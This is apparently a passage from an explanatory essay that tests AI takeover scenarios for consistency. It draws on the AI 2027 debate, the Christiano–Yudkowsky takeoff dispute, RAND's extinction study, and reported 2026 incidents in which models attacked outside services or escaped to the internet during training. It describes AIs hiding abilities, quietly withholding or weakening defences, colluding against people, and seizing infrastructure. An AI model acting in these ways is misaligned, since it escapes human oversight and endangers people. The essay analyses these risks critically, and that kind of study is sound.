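Competition can discourage caution. Suppose the first company to release a very powerful system determines the outcome, and six more months of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. If a company expects its rival to release an equally risky system in three months, waiting would leave the world facing the same 5% risk and lose the company the market. Both would do better if they agreed to keep testing and could check on each other. But Christiano expects an agreement not to build powerful AI to be difficult, because countries have often failed to coordinate even when the stakes were obvious and they had much less to gain by cheating than they would with AI.

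People might also give up control without deciding to. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes a mathematical model of group decisions in which AIs gradually join the groups. His team tracks how many humans and AIs belong to the coalitions that can decide an issue. If a committee of nine humans decides by majority vote and replaces one human with an AI each year, the five humans left after four years can still decide any issue by voting together. After the fifth replacement, the remaining four can't, although that change was no bigger than the others.

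Each of those AIs could have passed a test before joining. Boudreaux adds that the loss may be hard to reverse, because the AIs would have to agree to give power back and people might no longer have the skills to use it. But delegation doesn't always end this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may keep the right to overrule the AIs, the means to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

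Tests can also miss a fault, either because the machine hides it or because the testers are wrong about what their tests rule out.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's models attacked four services besides Hugging Face in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company paused some of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lieu, describes a similar case at Meta, where a model in development hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had made a setup error. Pinker relies on tests to catch problems before a machine can do harm, but these models did harm during the tests.

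On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the public internet, although the company had meant to give it only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) had assumed this couldn't happen. The company stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

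During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind. It said the company was still working towards full safety cases, like those in aviation. In November the company set out its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, because the July attack showed that isolated computing environments were not enough.

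Anthropic, whose models had also been involved in security incidents, slowed down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

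So builders test their systems and stop when something goes wrong. A scenario in which nobody reacts to any warning now looks unrealistic. But OpenAI's safety case failed two months after the July attack, on the question of whether a model could reach the internet, which is much easier to check than a model's goals. The pauses also lasted only weeks. In a plausible scenario, builders could test their system, pause, fix the faults they find and then continue with one they missed. That scenario is consistent, but whether it will happen is a question for forecasting.

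### One side advances and the other stands still

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment and races to stay ahead of China. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

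Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the leading AI in this scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He called this incompatible with the scenario's assumption that medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

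He estimated that better indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others. The three measures would reduce that to about 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case.

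Buterin accepted that an AI could still do terrible damage, but he thought a good chance of failure might deter it from attacking. Suppose Consensus-1 values its current position at 80, a successful attack at 100 and a failed one at 0. It would then attack only if its chance of success were above 80%.

Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and replied, "I don't see the contradiction." He had imagined that the leading companies would buy, join or crush their competitors during 2028, so the AIs that cured cancer would all be on the same side and nobody else would have an AI good enough to build the defences. Demski added in the comments that those AIs could simply fail to produce a defence that got in their way, or produce a poor one.

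This answer removes the contradiction, but Kokotajlo acknowledged that, as far as he remembered, the published scenario hadn't specified it. Buterin had found an unstated premise, that control over advanced AI becomes extremely concentrated within about two years. Because the scenario depends on that premise, it is less likely than it appeared.

The two sides also disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo thinks six months would probably be too much for defenders to make up. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, replied that a takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years, so being six months behind might be fine. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin said the answer depends on how AIs' abilities grow. Suppose the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader will be at 11 when the follower reaches 10.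 If each AI's percentage growth rate is instead proportional to its ability, the leader will be at 110 by then.

Having several rivals helps only if at least one of their AIs is safe. If each of four companies had an independent 30% chance of building a safe one, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 76%. But Demski pointed out that the companies would use similar methods and data. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 30%. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, worried that several unsafe AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson answered that one of these AIs might do better by informing on the others for a reward.

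Davidson also thought OpenBrain's employees could catch an AI that was holding back defences by asking human experts for the fifty most promising projects and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that the employees would agree on what an omission meant. He argued that outsiders can already list reforms OpenAI hasn't made, but this hasn't led to a consensus that the company is acting in bad faith.

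Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be much messier than the scenario, which was kept simple partly to save words. The clean, sudden attack is therefore an idealisation. He expects the conclusion to hold without it, because an AI that controls the armies and factories of both superpowers could also win a messy war. Buterin's air filters don't address that possibility, so his case then depends on whether local police forces and armies stay out of the AI's control.

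### The machines that came before

Christiano made a broader objection in 2022, writing that Yudkowsky's stories didn't seem consistent to him. He argued that by the time an AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier AIs would have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities while it waited to attack, because companies constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that training selects against any AI that doesn't do them.

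In the same post, Christiano said there was a good chance that AIs would deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he denied that such a coup would happen in a world that otherwise resembled the present.

Yudkowsky has replied that earlier AIs may not get the chance to change much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his example of self-driving cars, which need government approval. AI could cause a catastrophe without approval, so he thinks it might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. He has also compared AI with the first nuclear reactor, which had no effect on the world an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, even though it was already close to sustaining one.

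Progress so far looks more like Christiano's picture. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that capability had not yet jumped sharply, although companies were already relying heavily on AI for their own research. A commenter thought this showed little, because people were still directing most of that work. Another reported that Christiano, in a recent conversation, gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, defined as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year.

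The attacks of July 2026 also fit his argument, since fairly weak systems caused minor harm and their makers responded by adding monitoring. A writer can assume either gradual progress or a sudden jump, but it is inconsistent to defend a scenario by pointing to steady progress and then leave out the intermediate systems it would produce. Which kind of progress to expect is a question of forecasting, and the evidence from 2026 favours gradual progress without ruling out a later jump.

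### Attack and defence

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that countermeasures would spread along with AI. In the 2019 exchange about the coffee robot, he said that a second machine built only to neutralise a dangerous superintelligence would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. They often do at fixed tasks like chess, but a machine that has to stop a superintelligence from doing anything dangerous must be ready for hacking, persuasion, new weapons and plans nobody has thought of, so it can hardly be a specialist. LeCun's argument that countermeasures would spread is more useful, but it depends on how concentrated AI becomes, which Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about.

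Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders in the end, because developers with good AI tools can find the bugs in a program before they release it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. A proof covers every case it describes, not only the cases somebody tested. One result, for example, shows that certain programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

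These proofs cover only the properties somebody chose to state. They don't apply to larger inputs, and they can't protect a company when an employee gives a password to a persuasive caller.

Software already in use also has a large backlog of unrepaired flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger. Still, AI has made finding flaws much faster, while repairs often have to wait for a person to check and install them, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

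This evidence supports Buterin's view of what is technically possible and Kokotajlo's view of how slowly people might use it. A scenario in which the machine breaks into nearly everything is therefore more believable if it happens soon, before defenders have worked through the backlog, than after many years of AI-assisted repair.

### Who keeps the power stations running?

Even an AI with no capable opponents would depend on the people it threatens. Pinker called an AI without human cooperation "an impotent brain in a vat". He thought it would need new processors, energy and robots to act for it in order to improve itself, and that it could get these only if its victims worked to give it control of much of the engineered world.

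Researchers at RAND examined in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that no scenario could conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, and tried to refute it. They judged that firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. They thought engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases could in principle kill everyone, but only with great difficulty and not by accident. The Sociable summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

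Vermeer's team concluded that, to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt that objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without people afterwards. The last is necessary because some communities would isolate themselves and survive the initial attack.

An AI that still needs people's help can't kill them all and carry on. If a fifth of its computers failed each year and nobody replaced them, only about 11% would be left after ten years. The paperclip machine works for centuries, so it must have automated its mines, power stations and chip factories before it gets rid of the people who run them. A version in which it kills everyone before it can replace its own parts is inconsistent. *AI 2027* avoids this mistake because Consensus-1 spends months covering the land with factories and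 solar panels before it attacks.

That order makes the story coherent but adds a demanding condition. According to Coinlive, Buterin defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could keep civilisation going in robot bodies if every human disappeared. No present system comes close to that. How soon one could depends as much on robots and factories as on intelligence. People would see much of the construction but might not object. They might build the machine's infrastructure themselves for ordinary commercial reasons, long before they thought of themselves as victims, although Pinker thought it absurd that victims would do this.

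Some scenarios don't require the AI to outlast humanity. In Conitzer's, an AI that can't keep itself running for more than a year still kills everyone. But if RAND is right that a first attack would leave survivors, even that AI would have to keep running long enough to reach them, unless its weapon could do so by itself.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists similar conditions for a catastrophe that an AI causes by itself: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. It treats extinction as needing a separate argument, because people live in many places and can adapt, so some may survive even an unprecedented disaster. It also distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people stay alive, and perhaps prosperous, but can never regain influence over the future.

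A scenario can end in disempowerment even if the machine can't run the world's industry alone, because people could go on operating the power stations and chip factories for wages, as they do now. The machine would have to keep them cooperating for as long as it depended on them, so it would need to understand very well what they want.
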